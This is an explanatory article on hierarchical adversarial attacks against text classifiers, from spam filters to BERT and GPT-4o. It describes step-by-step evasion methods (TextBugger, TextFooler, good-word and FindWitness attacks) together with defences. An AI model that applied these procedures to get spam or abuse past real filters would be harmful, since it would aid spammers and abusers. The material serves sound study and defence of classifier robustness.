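# Hierarchical adversarial attacks on text classifiers

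## What does it mean to change a document's label by editing one of its parts?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate mail". A hierarchical adversarial attack tries to change that label with small edits. The attacker first finds the sentences or phrases on which the document's label depends, then changes words only within them. The attack succeeds if the classifier returns a different label but a human reader would still give the document its original one.

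"Hierarchical" refers here to the order of the search, from document to sentence to word. Hierarchical classification is the separate task of sorting texts into a tree of categories, such as science, then physics, then optics. A hierarchical attack doesn't require such a tree, and the classifier it targets usually has only two labels.

Spam filters were an early target, with adversarial examples dating back to 2004 according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Spammers want their messages delivered, and people who post abusive comments want them to stay up. Sentiment analysis, which sorts opinions into favourable and unfavourable, matters to sellers because recommendation systems use its labels to rank products. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) attacked commercial services for sentiment analysis and toxicity detection. Amazon's sentiment service labelled one film review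 negative with 100% confidence, then positive with 89% confidence after the researchers altered three words ("unfortunately", "terrible" and "weak"). Perspective, a tool that scores comments for toxicity, went from 92% toxic to 78% non-toxic on one comment after they altered three swear words.

These were researchers' demonstrations, and real adversaries may use simpler methods. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. About 100 of them were adversarial, and their makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without running any optimisation. That case concerns images, but it is a reason to read published attacks on text as measurements of what an adversary could do.

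### Same reader, different label

Most classifiers assign each class a confidence between 0 and 1, and the class with the highest confidence becomes the label. Li and colleagues give the example of an online sentiment service that returns confidences for positive, neutral and negative, which add up to 1. With only two classes, the label changes when the confidence in the original class falls below one half.

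An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier err. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, distinguish poisoning attacks from evasion attacks. In a poisoning attack, the adversary tampers with the classifier's training data. In an evasion attack, the classifier is already trained and fixed, and the adversary can change only its input. Hierarchical attacks are evasion attacks. Xu and colleagues also distinguish targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, from non-targeted attacks, which accept any wrong label. When there are only two labels, targeted and non-targeted attacks are the same.

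The idea of adversarial attacks came to text from image recognition, where an attacker can alter the pixels of a photograph so slightly that nobody sees a difference. Text can't be changed invisibly, because two different strings of words are always distinguishable, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. The standard for text is therefore that a reader may notice the edit but must still give the document its original label. This requirement is label preservation, which *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls validity.

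An attack program cannot consult a human reader at every step, so it relies on a stand-in. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write the two conditions for a text X and its edited version X′ as

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X, X′) ≥ ε,

where F is the classifier, Sim is a computed score of how similar the two texts are, and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. Their attack, TextFooler, obtains Sim by turning each text into a vector and measuring the angle between the vectors.

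An edit can keep a text's meaning and still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" when the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's. A more common problem is that the computed similarity stays high although the original meaning is lost. In one review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, but a reader's might too, and human studies of edited texts have found many such cases.

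Besides preserving meaning, Morris and colleagues list three constraints that an attacker may choose to respect: correct grammar, few changed characters, and an appearance that raises no suspicion. Which ones matter depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs clean grammar. Someone uploading a pirated document doesn't need to hide the changes, because its readers know about them and do not mind.

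### Three kinds of edit

Take a film review of four sentences:

> The acting is superb. The plot drags in the middle. The photography is beautiful. The ending feels rushed.

Suppose a review praises a film's acting and photography but not its plot or ending. A sentiment classifier labels the review positive with confidence 0.70, and a human reader also takes it for a mild recommendation. The attacker wants the classifier to return "negative" without changing the reader's impression.

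The smallest edit replaces one word, such as changing "The acting is superb" to "The acting is terrific". A single synonym is sometimes enough to change the label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, show a classifier that labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence and "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100%. That classifier was built on BERT, a pretrained language model from Google that is the standard target in this literature. A misspelling such as "supreb" can also change the label. Li and colleagues explain that many classifiers have a fixed dictionary and treat every string outside it as the same unknown word, so the classifier misses the praise while a reader still understands it. However, a spell checker often undoes misspellings, as *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) notes.

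A larger edit rewrites a phrase or a whole sentence, for example by changing "The photography is beautiful" to "It is lovely to look at". This gives the attacker far more variants to try, since word order and grammar can change as well as vocabulary.

The attacker can also leave every original word in place and insert new text, such as "I saw it on a Tuesday". The added sentence is irrelevant to the film's quality, so it should not change a reader's label. According to the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), such sentences can go anywhere in the input as long as they are grammatical. Rewritten and inserted sentences are easier to recognize as edits than swapped synonyms are.

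Changing "superb" to "wooden" would probably turn the label too, but it would turn the reader's with it. That is just a different review.

### What the attacker can see

How an attacker finds the right words depends on how much of the classifier they can see. An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters, and can directly calculate how strongly each word affects the model's confidence. Few outsiders have such access. According to NIST, the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case.

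With black-box access, the attacker can only submit texts and see the classifier's output. Each submission is a query. In a score-based attack, the output includes the confidence in each class. If replacing "superb" in a review lowers the classifier's confidence in "positive" from 0.70 to 0.62, the attacker knows that the edit helped and can build on it. In a hard-label attack, which NIST calls decision-based, the output is only the label. The label is "positive" both before and after the same replacement, so the attacker cannot tell whether an edit helped until the label changes.

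Sources differ on how often services return confidence scores. *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) notes that the language services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft return them, but a social media platform that screens comments does not. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) says most real-world services withhold them. Both consider the hard-label setting, where the attacker sees only the predicted label, more realistic for an outside attacker.

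### Measuring an attack

Researchers begin with original accuracy, the share of test documents that the classifier labels correctly before anyone touches them. They attack those documents and count again, which gives after-attack accuracy. The success rate is the share of originally correct labels that the attack overturned. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* works through a case with 200 texts. The classifier got 157 right, an original accuracy of 78.5%. The attack overturned 128 of the 157, a success rate of 81.5%. That left 29 correct labels out of 200, an after-attack accuracy of 14.5%. The three figures are tied together:

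success rate = (original accuracy − after-attack accuracy) / original accuracy.

Saxena describes the success rate as the simple difference between the two accuracies, but the published figures follow the formula above. For example, a fall from 90.3% to 32.5% is reported as a success rate of 64.0%.

Two more measures are the number of queries the attacker makes to the classifier and the share of words changed, which is the number of positions at which the edited text differs from the original, divided by the length of the text. The table shows all of these measures for Jin and colleagues' tests of TextFooler, a score-based, word-by-word attack, against BERT. The third-to-last column is calculated from the accuracies.

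| Test texts | Average length (words) | Original accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, one-sentence film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG, news items sorted by topic | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp, reviews of businesses | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDb, full film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
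| Fake News, whole articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

An attack's success rate can mislead if it is reported without the share of words changed. Guo and colleagues ran four hard-label attacks on Yelp reviews with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the classifier and a limit of 200 queries. All four had the same success rate, 50.7%, because they started from the same random replacement of words and only then tried to repair the text. But their own method, LBA, ended with 22% of the words changed, while the other three ended with 31% to 35%. When a third of a review's words have been replaced, its original label may well no longer fit.

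### Why look for sentences first

The table shows queries rising almost in step with length. Queries are an outside attacker's scarcest resource, because services charge for them or cap free use. Sending many nearly identical texts also risks detection. Guo and colleagues give this risk as a reason to limit queries, as do Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021) in *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information*.

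Word-by-word attacks use some of their queries to find out which words matter. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence falls, so a 215-word review takes 215 queries before the first replacement. If the review has 12 sentences of about 18 words each, testing each sentence first takes 12 queries. If two of them matter, testing their 36 words brings the total to 48.

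That saving is limited. On the IMDb reviews, TextFooler uses only about a fifth of its 1,134 queries to rank words, and most of the rest to try out synonyms. Searching for sentences can also take many queries. Saxena's TextDecepter, which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TextHacker*, describe as hierarchical because it picks out a sentence and then a critical word in it, needed about 1,720 queries per review against BERT on the same collection. However, it used only the classifier's labels, which are much less informative than confidence scores.

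The better argument for starting with sentences is that most sentences in a review report facts and the verdict depends on a few, as Li and colleagues argue. Classifiers may rely on even less of the text. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) reports that changing a handful of words in a long review was enough to mislead the target model, and takes this as a sign that the model, unlike a human reader, bases its decision on only a few words. TextDecepter overturned 65% of BERT's correct labels on IMDb by changing 2.1% of the words, which is four or five words in a review of average length. The reviews whose labels did not change may be the ones whose opinion is spread more evenly.

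To predict how editing a sentence will affect a document's label, an attacker needs to know more than that the sentence matters. In the film review, weakening the praise for the acting should move the label closer to negative, but only if that sentence makes its own contribution regardless of the sentences around it. Many hierarchical attacks rely on this assumption, called additive evidence.

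## What follows if the evidence for a class adds up across the parts?

Linear classifiers, which many spam filters have used, add up evidence by design. They give every word a fixed weight, sum the weights of the words in a document, and compare the total with a threshold. They therefore show most clearly what an attacker can do with additive evidence.

### How a spam filter becomes a sum

Naive Bayes was the most popular kind of spam filter when Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied how spammers get past it. The filter learns from labelled emails how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It then makes the "naive" assumption that, within each class, the words occur independently of one another. Under that assumption the probabilities multiply, and the odds that an email with words x₁ to xₙ is spam are

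P(spam | email) / P(legit | email) = [P(spam) / P(legit)] × [P(x₁ | spam) / P(x₁ | legit)] × … × [P(xₙ | spam) / P(xₙ | legit)].

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)].

The term before the sum is the prior, which depends only on how common spam is overall. Each term inside the sum is the weight of one word. It is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail.

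Suppose half of all email is spam, so that the prior term is zero. "Winner" occurs in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, which gives it a weight of log 8, or about +2.1. "Meeting" occurs in 1% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, so its weight is log 1/5, about −1.6. An email with both words scores about +0.5, and the filter calls it spam. If the sender adds "Thursday", which occurs in 1% of spam and 3% of legitimate mail, the score falls by 1.1 to about −0.6 and the email gets through. (Absent words also contribute small terms, which this example leaves out.)

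A maximum-entropy filter, better known as logistic regression, has the same form. It models the odds directly as

P(spam | email) / P(legit | email) = exp(λ₀ + λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ),

where xᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The logarithm of the odds is again a constant plus one weight for each word present. The two filters differ in how they arrive at the weights. Naive Bayes calculates each weight separately from word frequencies, while logistic regression adjusts all the weights together until they predict the labels of the training emails as well as possible.

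If the evidence for a class adds up across words, it also adds up across sentences, because a sentence's evidence is the sum of its words' weights. A small exception is a filter that records only whether a word is present. It counts a word once even if the word occurs in two sentences, so deleting it from one of them doesn't change the evidence.

### The margin and the sorted sum

For a document with n parts, the additive model is

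score = b + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ,

where eᵢ is the evidence of part i and b is a constant, such as the prior term in naive Bayes. The classifier returns "positive" if the score is zero or above, and "negative" if it is below zero. A positive document's margin is then simply its score. If an attacker's edits lower the evidence of the parts by d₁, d₂ and so on, the label flips when the total drop exceeds the margin.

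The film review from the previous section can serve as an example, with b set to zero and invented values for the evidence:

| Sentence | Evidence | Largest drop an edit can cause |
|---|---|---|
| The acting is superb. | +3.0 | 1.0 |
| The photography is beautiful. | +1.0 | 0.8 |
| The plot drags in the middle. | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| The ending feels rushed. | −1.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole review | +1.5 | 2.3 |

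The drops are limited because a human reader must still give the edited review the same label. The margin is 1.5 and the largest drop is 1.0, so no single edit flips the classifier's label. Editing the acting and photography sentences together lowers the score by 1.8, to −0.3, and the classifier returns "negative".

Editing the acting and photography sentences is enough to change the label, and every successful attack on this review has to edit both. If the acting sentence is left alone, edits to the other three lower the score by only 1.3. If the photography sentence is left alone, they lower it by exactly 1.5, which brings the score to zero but not below it. A defender who could prevent edits to either sentence would therefore protect the label.

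An attacker gains most by editing the sentence whose evidence can be reduced the most, which may not be the sentence that carries the most evidence. If the praise for the acting had no milder synonyms, that sentence would still carry the most evidence but would be a poor place to edit. Ranking sentences by their evidence therefore only approximates ranking them by how far that evidence can be reduced.

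In general, the attacker sorts the drops from largest to smallest and adds them up until the total passes the margin. The number of drops in that total is the smallest number of parts that need editing. Because the drops don't affect one another, the attacker doesn't have to test combinations of sentences. For a review of 12 sentences, the attacker measures 12 drops instead of trying up to 4,095 combinations.

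*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) works out this plan for a linear spam filter whose weights the attacker knows. The attacker goes through the vocabulary in decreasing order of absolute weight, inserting words with negative weights and disguising words with positive ones, up to the permitted number of changes. The test used 10,000 emails from the public TREC 2007 collection and eight versions of two linear filters, which performed very similarly when not under attack. None of them caught any spam after 30 to 50 changed words, depending on the version, even with a threshold that would block a tenth of legitimate mail.

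The defender can use the same sum to guarantee that a label will hold. If the k largest drops add up to no more than the margin, no attack on k parts can change the label. The review above has this guarantee for one edited sentence but not for two. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves a version for linear classifiers with numerical inputs. If an attacker can shift each input by at most ε, the score can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so a document with a larger margin keeps its label.

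A defender using the sum needs more reliable estimates of the drops than an attacker does, because underestimating a drop invalidates the defender's guarantee but only makes the attacker miss an opportunity. The defender can get the drops directly from the weights of a linear filter, but finding a reliable upper limit is much harder for a neural classifier and for sentences that an attacker may reword freely.

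A defender can also take the sum into account while training the classifier. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) trains linear classifiers on the assumption that an adversary will delete the K most helpful features, such as words or pixels, from every example. For each training example, the method subtracts the K largest contributions from the margin, and it chooses weights that make the remaining margins as large as possible. This discourages reliance on a few strong features. In a synthetic test with one highly informative feature, a standard classifier made more errors the more often that feature went missing, while the error rate of the classifier trained with this method stayed roughly constant. The method's guarantee covers only deletions, but spammers can also insert words.

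### Good words

In a good word attack, the spammer keeps the sales pitch unchanged and adds words that are typical of legitimate email. In the additive model, each added word is a new part with negative evidence, so the spammer needs enough of them to outweigh the margin.

Lowd and Meek measured how many. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled, then tested them on 10,000 later messages to other users. To compare the filters fairly, they set each threshold so that the filter blocked 10% of legitimate email. That false-positive rate is high, though some of it came from users' labelling mistakes. They also briefly tried 5% and found the filters more vulnerable, as expected, because a filter that blocks less legitimate mail has a higher threshold, so spam exceeds it by a smaller margin.

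They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. A word with a weight of −0.01 covers 1% of that distance, and a list of words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through. On this scale, the most negative weight was −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum-entropy filter. The maximum-entropy filter was more accurate, missing 31% less spam, but a single feature could cover nearly two thirds of the distance to its threshold.

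Without feedback from the filter, a spammer has to guess which words are good. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because many spammers were already padding their emails with them. Words that are frequent in ordinary English helped, but with most word lists the spammer would have needed more than 1,000 of them. The best guesses were words that are much more frequent in ordinary text than in spam. Naive Bayes calculates its weights from a similar ratio of frequencies, so the spammer was in effect building a rough copy of the filter from public text. With the right source of ordinary text, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. Reuters news articles gave the best list against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy.

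A spammer who has an account behind the filter can send test messages and see which ones it blocks. This made the lists much shorter:

| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes: words needed (queries) | Maximum entropy: words needed (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Testing until enough good words turn up | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Testing for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

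So 150 words or fewer were enough without feedback, and 30 with it. The last two rows differ mainly in how many test emails the attacker has to send. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 test emails is reasonable to get 10 million messages past a filter, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts.

They estimated these word counts from average weights, which makes sense only because the filters sum word weights. In a separate experiment, they added up to 100 words to each actual message, chosen at random from a list of the 1,000 best words. The naive Bayes filter then blocked 87% less spam, and the maximum entropy filter blocked 99.9% less.

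### A message that is only just spam

The attacker sees only the label of each test message, so this is a hard-label attack. A single good word rarely changes the label of a typical spam message, so Lowd and Meek built a message that the filter barely classifies as spam, so that adding one good word is enough to change its label.

A procedure they call FindWitness builds this message from one legitimate email and one spam email:

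1. Start with the legitimate email and remove, one at a time, the words that the spam email lacks.
2. Then add, one at a time, the words that occur only in the spam email.
3. Submit each version to the filter and stop when the label changes to spam.

The label must change at some point, because the procedure would otherwise end with the words of the spam email, which is classified as spam. The last two versions differ by a single word, and one is classified as legitimate and the other as spam. Suppose the last legitimate version scores −0.03 and adding "discount", with a weight of +0.05, brings it to +0.02. The spammer doesn't see these numbers but now has a message very close to the threshold.

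The spammer then adds each word in a dictionary to this message, one word per query, and lists those for which the filter classifies the result as legitimate. A word with a weight of −0.04 would change the example message's classification and one with −0.01 would not, so the test misses weak good words, but it never lists a bad one.

Suppose a linear filter labels one message as spam and another as legitimate, and the two are identical except that one contains an extra word. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, prove that the sign of that word's weight follows from the labels. The spam message scores above the threshold and the legitimate one does not, so the spam message has the higher score. The shared words contribute equally to both scores, so the difference equals the contribution of the extra word. If the spam message is the one without the word, the word's weight must be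 negative.

The same cancellation makes the result useful for other messages. A word's weight in a linear filter doesn't depend on its neighbours, so a word that changes the test message's label will lower the score of every spam message that doesn't already contain it. If a word's effect depended on context, a word that helped in one message might do nothing in another, and the spammer would have to repeat the search for each message. TextDecepter, the hard-label attack on sentences, uses a related method when it combines sentences of a document into test texts called aggregates.

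To find the best good words, the spammer needs to compare their weights, again using only labels. Lowd and Meek added a spam-like word and a good word to the test message together. The good word outweighs the spam-like one if the message becomes legitimate and is weaker if the message remains spam, give or take the test message's small margin. Each spam-like word divides the good words into a stronger and a weaker group, and the search continues in whichever group can still affect the final list. Before any comparison, the spammer has to test each of the 23,000 dictionary words on the message that is only just spam, to find the good words, and again on its legitimate twin, to find the spam-like ones. Those tests make up about 46,000 of the 60,000 or more queries in the last row of the table.

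FindWitness can fail. If the last word it changes has a very large weight, the resulting message may lie well above the threshold, and few other words will have enough weight to change its label. The spammer can then start over with a different pair of emails. In the tests for *Adversarial Learning*, the attacker could change only words in the body of the email, and 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy ended without a pair that differed in one word, because other features of the messages, such as the subject line, had decided the label.

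Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether any such pair exists for a given word is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. A word with a tiny weight can change the label only if the other words bring the total almost exactly to the threshold, and finding such a combination amounts to picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total. This difficulty does little to protect a filter, since a spammer doesn't need words with tiny weights.

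*Adversarial Learning* also shows how an attacker can disguise one message with few changes. The attacker starts from a legitimate email and counts each difference from the desired spam message as one change. The procedure then undoes any unnecessary change, and replaces two changes with one wherever the label stays legitimate. When no such step remains, the result has at most twice as many changes as the best possible solution. The proof relies on the evidence adding up across changes. If a solution with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of its changes would have to add more evidence for the legitimate label than some pair in the current message, and the procedure would have found that swap.

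In practice, the attack did better than the proof guarantees. When FindWitness succeeded, the attacker's messages never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, and more than half were within 17% of it. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median message needed 23 changed words against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy, but took 261,000 and 119,000 queries. Restricting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words cut the queries to 25,000 and 10,000 and raised the number of changes only to 34 and 12.

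### Taking the good words away

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only frequent retraining effective. Once spammers overuse a good word, it begins to appear in the filter's spam examples and loses its negative weight. A filter could also look for lists of unrelated words, but spammers can hide good words in plausible paragraphs copied from the internet. It could give wrong answers at random to confuse test queries, but a spammer can repeat the queries and average the answers.

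To test this, they added good words to the spam in half of their test messages, retrained the filters with these messages included, and tried the same attack on the other half. The retrained filters blocked about as much spam as the originals had before any attack. The largest loss was 0.15%, for the maximum-entropy filter against the list of best words, and in some cases the filters improved slightly.

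Lowd and Meek call this result preliminary, and the test favoured the defender. They duplicated the attack messages in training to give them extra weight, and chose the number of copies that worked best on test data. More importantly, the attacker kept using the old list of good words. A retrained filter is still a sum with some negative weights, so a spammer can search it for new good words. The defence works only if retraining is faster than that search, which Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" is the case.

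Smaller weights make a filter somewhat harder to defeat. When Lowd and Meek trained the maximum-entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, went further and prohibited all negative weights. Without this restriction, adding the right seven words to spam from TREC 2006, or the right four to spam from TREC 2007, got all of it past a logistic regression filter. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* reported 30 to 50 changes, but it counted a filter as beaten only if it caught nothing even at a much stricter threshold. With the restriction, no word can count in an email's favour, so adding words can never lower its spam score, and spammers have to remove or disguise their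 own words instead. The restriction also lowered accuracy when there was no attack, from 96.5% to 82.6% on the 2006 emails and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the 2007 ones. Other researchers kept the negative weights and split each email into segments, so that good words in one segment could not cancel out spam in another.

### Good words today

Spammers still pad their messages, and many now hide the padding from the reader. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* reports that senders of malicious emails widely use formatting code to hide irrelevant text in them. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) counts more than a million such attacks since April 2026 in a single campaign offering fake retail rewards. Both companies sell email security, so they have an interest in the threat, but the method is a simple extension of the good word attack. Hiding the text also removes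 the problem of label preservation, since the recipient sees only the original message.

Modern filters are often neural networks, which don't have one fixed weight per word. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, attacked six of them as if they did. They submitted each word on its own to an LSTM, a neural network that reads text in sequence, and used the resulting spam probability as the word's weight. Deleting words chosen by these weights reduced the LSTM's accuracy on a collection of emails from 98.6% to 65.4%. It also reduced the accuracy of a transformer, the type of network behind BERT, from 97.2% to 85.7%, even though the weights came from the LSTM. When they instead chose words by how much removing them from a full email changed the LSTM's output, accuracy fell only to 96.7% for the LSTM and 90.6% for the transformer.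 Weights that ignore context were thus good enough to guide an attack on both networks.

Inserting whole sentences gave a less even result. Hotoğlu and colleagues chose sentences by the total weight of their words and inserted them into emails of the opposite class. A legitimate sentence in spam lowered the transformer's accuracy only from 97.2% to 96.3%, while a spam sentence in legitimate mail lowered it to 56.0%. An additive model can account for this if the spam emails had much wider margins than the legitimate ones, or if the spam sentences carried much more evidence. The transformer may also not add up evidence across sentences at all, and accuracy figures alone cannot show which explanation is right.

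## How are the decisive sentences found when the classifier reveals its confidence?

A score-based attacker has to estimate how much each part of a text matters to a neural classifier from changes in the classifier's confidence. TextBugger, Li and colleagues' attack on commercial services, relies on such estimates. Its black-box version looks for important sentences and then for important words within them. Its white-box version gets the importance of every word directly from the model and skips the sentence stage.

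### TextBugger step by step

The black-box attack runs as follows:

1. Split the document into sentences.
2. Submit each sentence to the classifier on its own.
3. Discard every sentence whose own label differs from the document's, and sort the rest by the classifier's confidence in that label, highest first.
4. In the top sentence, score each word by how far the confidence falls when that word is deleted.
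5. Take the word with the highest score, try five edits on it in the full document, and keep the edit that lowers the confidence most.
6. Stop if the label has changed, and give up if the computed similarity to the original has fallen to 0.8 or below. Otherwise continue with the next word, and move to the next sentence when the current one has no words left.

In symbols, the score of a word w in step 4 is

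C(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w),

where x is the text and F_y(x) is the classifier's confidence in the original label y.

Four of the five edits are misspellings. The attacker can insert a space into "foolish" ("f oolish"), delete a letter ("folish"), swap two neighbouring letters ("fooilsh"), or replace a character with one that looks similar or sits next to it on the keyboard ("fo0lish"). The fifth edit replaces the whole word with one of similar meaning, such as "silly".

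In the earlier example of a review with 12 sentences of 18 words each, the attacker needs only 30 queries for ranking if editing the top-ranked sentence is enough, plus five for each word edited.

The drawback of this saving is that the attacker works through every word of the top sentence before moving to the next, so it edits a weak word in the top sentence before a strong word in the second. Step 5 measures the effect of an edit, but the attacker orders the sentences only by how much evidence they seem to carry.

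### A sentence alone and a sentence in context

TextBugger assumes that the classifier's confidence in an isolated sentence measures what the sentence contributes to the document. This is true in the additive model, where a sentence on its own scores b + eᵢ. Since b is the same for every sentence, sorting by confidence also sorts by evidence.

In the earlier four-sentence film review, with b set to zero and confidence calculated from the score as in logistic regression, the classifier's confidence in "positive" is 0.95 for the acting sentence alone, 0.73 for the photography, 0.27 for the plot and 0.18 for the ending. TextBugger would discard the plot and the ending and start with the acting. Discarding them would lose little, because they account for only 0.5 of the 2.3 by which edits could lower the score.

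The attacker could instead delete each sentence from the document and measure the change, as TextBugger does with words. In the additive model, deleting sentence i lowers the score by exactly eᵢ, so both methods produce the same ranking. They also need about the same number of queries, one per sentence, plus one for the full document if the attacker doesn't yet know the classifier's confidence on it.

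TextBugger and the deletion method can rank sentences differently when a sentence's effect on the label depends on the sentences around it. For example, a negative review might read "The first film was a masterpiece. This one is not." Shown only the first sentence, the classifier would probably label it positive, so TextBugger would discard it. The second sentence means little without the first, so TextBugger might rank it low or discard it too. If it discards both, the attack has nothing left to edit. The deletion method would correctly find that the label depends on the second sentence, because deleting it leaves only praise.

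Deletion can also miss decisive sentences. Suppose a filter flags a comment as toxic if any sentence in it is abusive, and a comment contains two abusive sentences. Deleting either one leaves the other, so the filter's confidence hardly changes and both sentences appear unimportant. Testing each sentence alone would reveal that both matter, because the filter would flag each one.

### The results of 2018

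Li and colleagues attacked ten sentiment classifiers: nine online services and fastText, a model that Facebook had released. They used the long IMDB film reviews and the short MR ones. For comparison they ran DeepWordBug, an earlier attack that misspells important words and has no sentence stage. It changed 10% of the words in every case. These are some of the IMDB results:

| Service | TextBugger: success rate | Words changed | Seconds | DeepWordBug: success rate | Seconds |
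|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100% | 1.2% | 4.61 | 68.1% | 43.98 |
| Microsoft | 100% | 5.7% | 23.01 | 56.3% | 182.08 |
| IBM | 97.1% | 8.6% | 99.28 | 34.5% | 690.59 |
| TheySay | 94.3% | 4.1% | 134.03 | 9.5% | 888.95 |
| Google | 70.1% | 1.9% | 33.47 | 43.6% | 266.69 |
| Mashape | 65.7% | 6.1% | 117.13 | 31.1% | 585.72 |

TextBugger's success rates on MR ranged from 65.5% to 98.8%. The attack was somewhat less successful against five toxic-comment detectors, including Google's Perspective, where it overturned between 58% and 82% of the correct labels.

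The edits seldom confused human readers. Li and colleagues showed 500 original and 500 adversarial texts to crowd workers, who correctly labeled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the adversarial texts. When asked to mark anything suspicious, the workers caught 30% of the errors the attack added and 38% of the errors already in the text. Half of the adversarial texts came from the white-box version of the attack, but both versions make the same five kinds of edit.

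Document length had little effect on the success rate in tests on Google's, IBM's and Microsoft's services with texts of up to 200 words. Longer texts took more time to attack on Google's and Microsoft's services, and the attacks changed the confidence less on Google's and IBM's. On IBM's service, the time stopped rising at about 60 words. Li and colleagues found that the total length of the edited sentences grew quickly up to that point and hardly at all beyond it. This fits their view that a review's label depends on a few sentences however long the review is, although they checked it on only one service.

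All these figures are out of date, because newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problem in their next versions.

### Two defences

Since most of the edits are misspellings, an obvious defence is to correct the spelling before classifying the text. Li and colleagues ran their adversarial texts through a context-aware Microsoft spell checker. On IMDB, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon's service and from 97.1% to 27.1% against IBM's. The checker undid fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, so an attacker who expects a spell checker can rely more on those. The test also favoured the defender, because the attacker had chosen the edits without the checker in place. An attacker who queried a service with a built-in checker would see which edits survive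 it.

The other defence was adversarial training, which adds attacked texts with their correct labels to the training data. Li and colleagues tried it only against the white-box version. After they added 2,000 such texts to 25,000 IMDB reviews, the success rate against an LSTM fell from 86.7% to 11.6%, and the model's accuracy on ordinary reviews from 90.7% to 88.6%. A convolutional network, which detects short, informative sequences of words, lost more accuracy, from 89.4% to 85.3%. Li and colleagues note that the defender needs to know the attack and have enough examples of it, but real attackers keep both private.

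### Searching block by block

An attacker can also divide a long text into blocks that ignore sentence boundaries. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, use blocks of 40 consecutive words. They delete each block from the document, measure how much the classifier's output changes, and start with the block that causes the largest change. This measures a block's effect within the whole document, whereas TextBugger scores each sentence on its own. It also ignores the direction of the change, so a block that is evidence against the document's label can rank high, while TextBugger would discard such a sentence.

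Within a block, the attack looks for a good combination of synonyms. TextBugger and TextFooler choose one word at a time and never revisit a choice. For three words with five options each, including the original, such a search tests at most 13 of the 125 possible versions of the text. Lee and colleagues allow all 125 but test only the promising ones. They choose these by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of earlier queries and uses its predictions to pick the next query.

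The statistical model assumes that similar versions of a text get similar scores, and it learns which words matter for that similarity. Each position i in the text has a parameter βᵢ. A different word at that position multiplies the similarity of two versions by exp(−1/βᵢ), so changes matter more where βᵢ is small. If the attack has gone through every block without changing the label, it ranks the blocks again by the sum of 1/βᵢ over their positions. This new ranking draws on all the edits tried so far instead of a single deletion. Once the label has changed, a final search looks for versions with fewer changed words.

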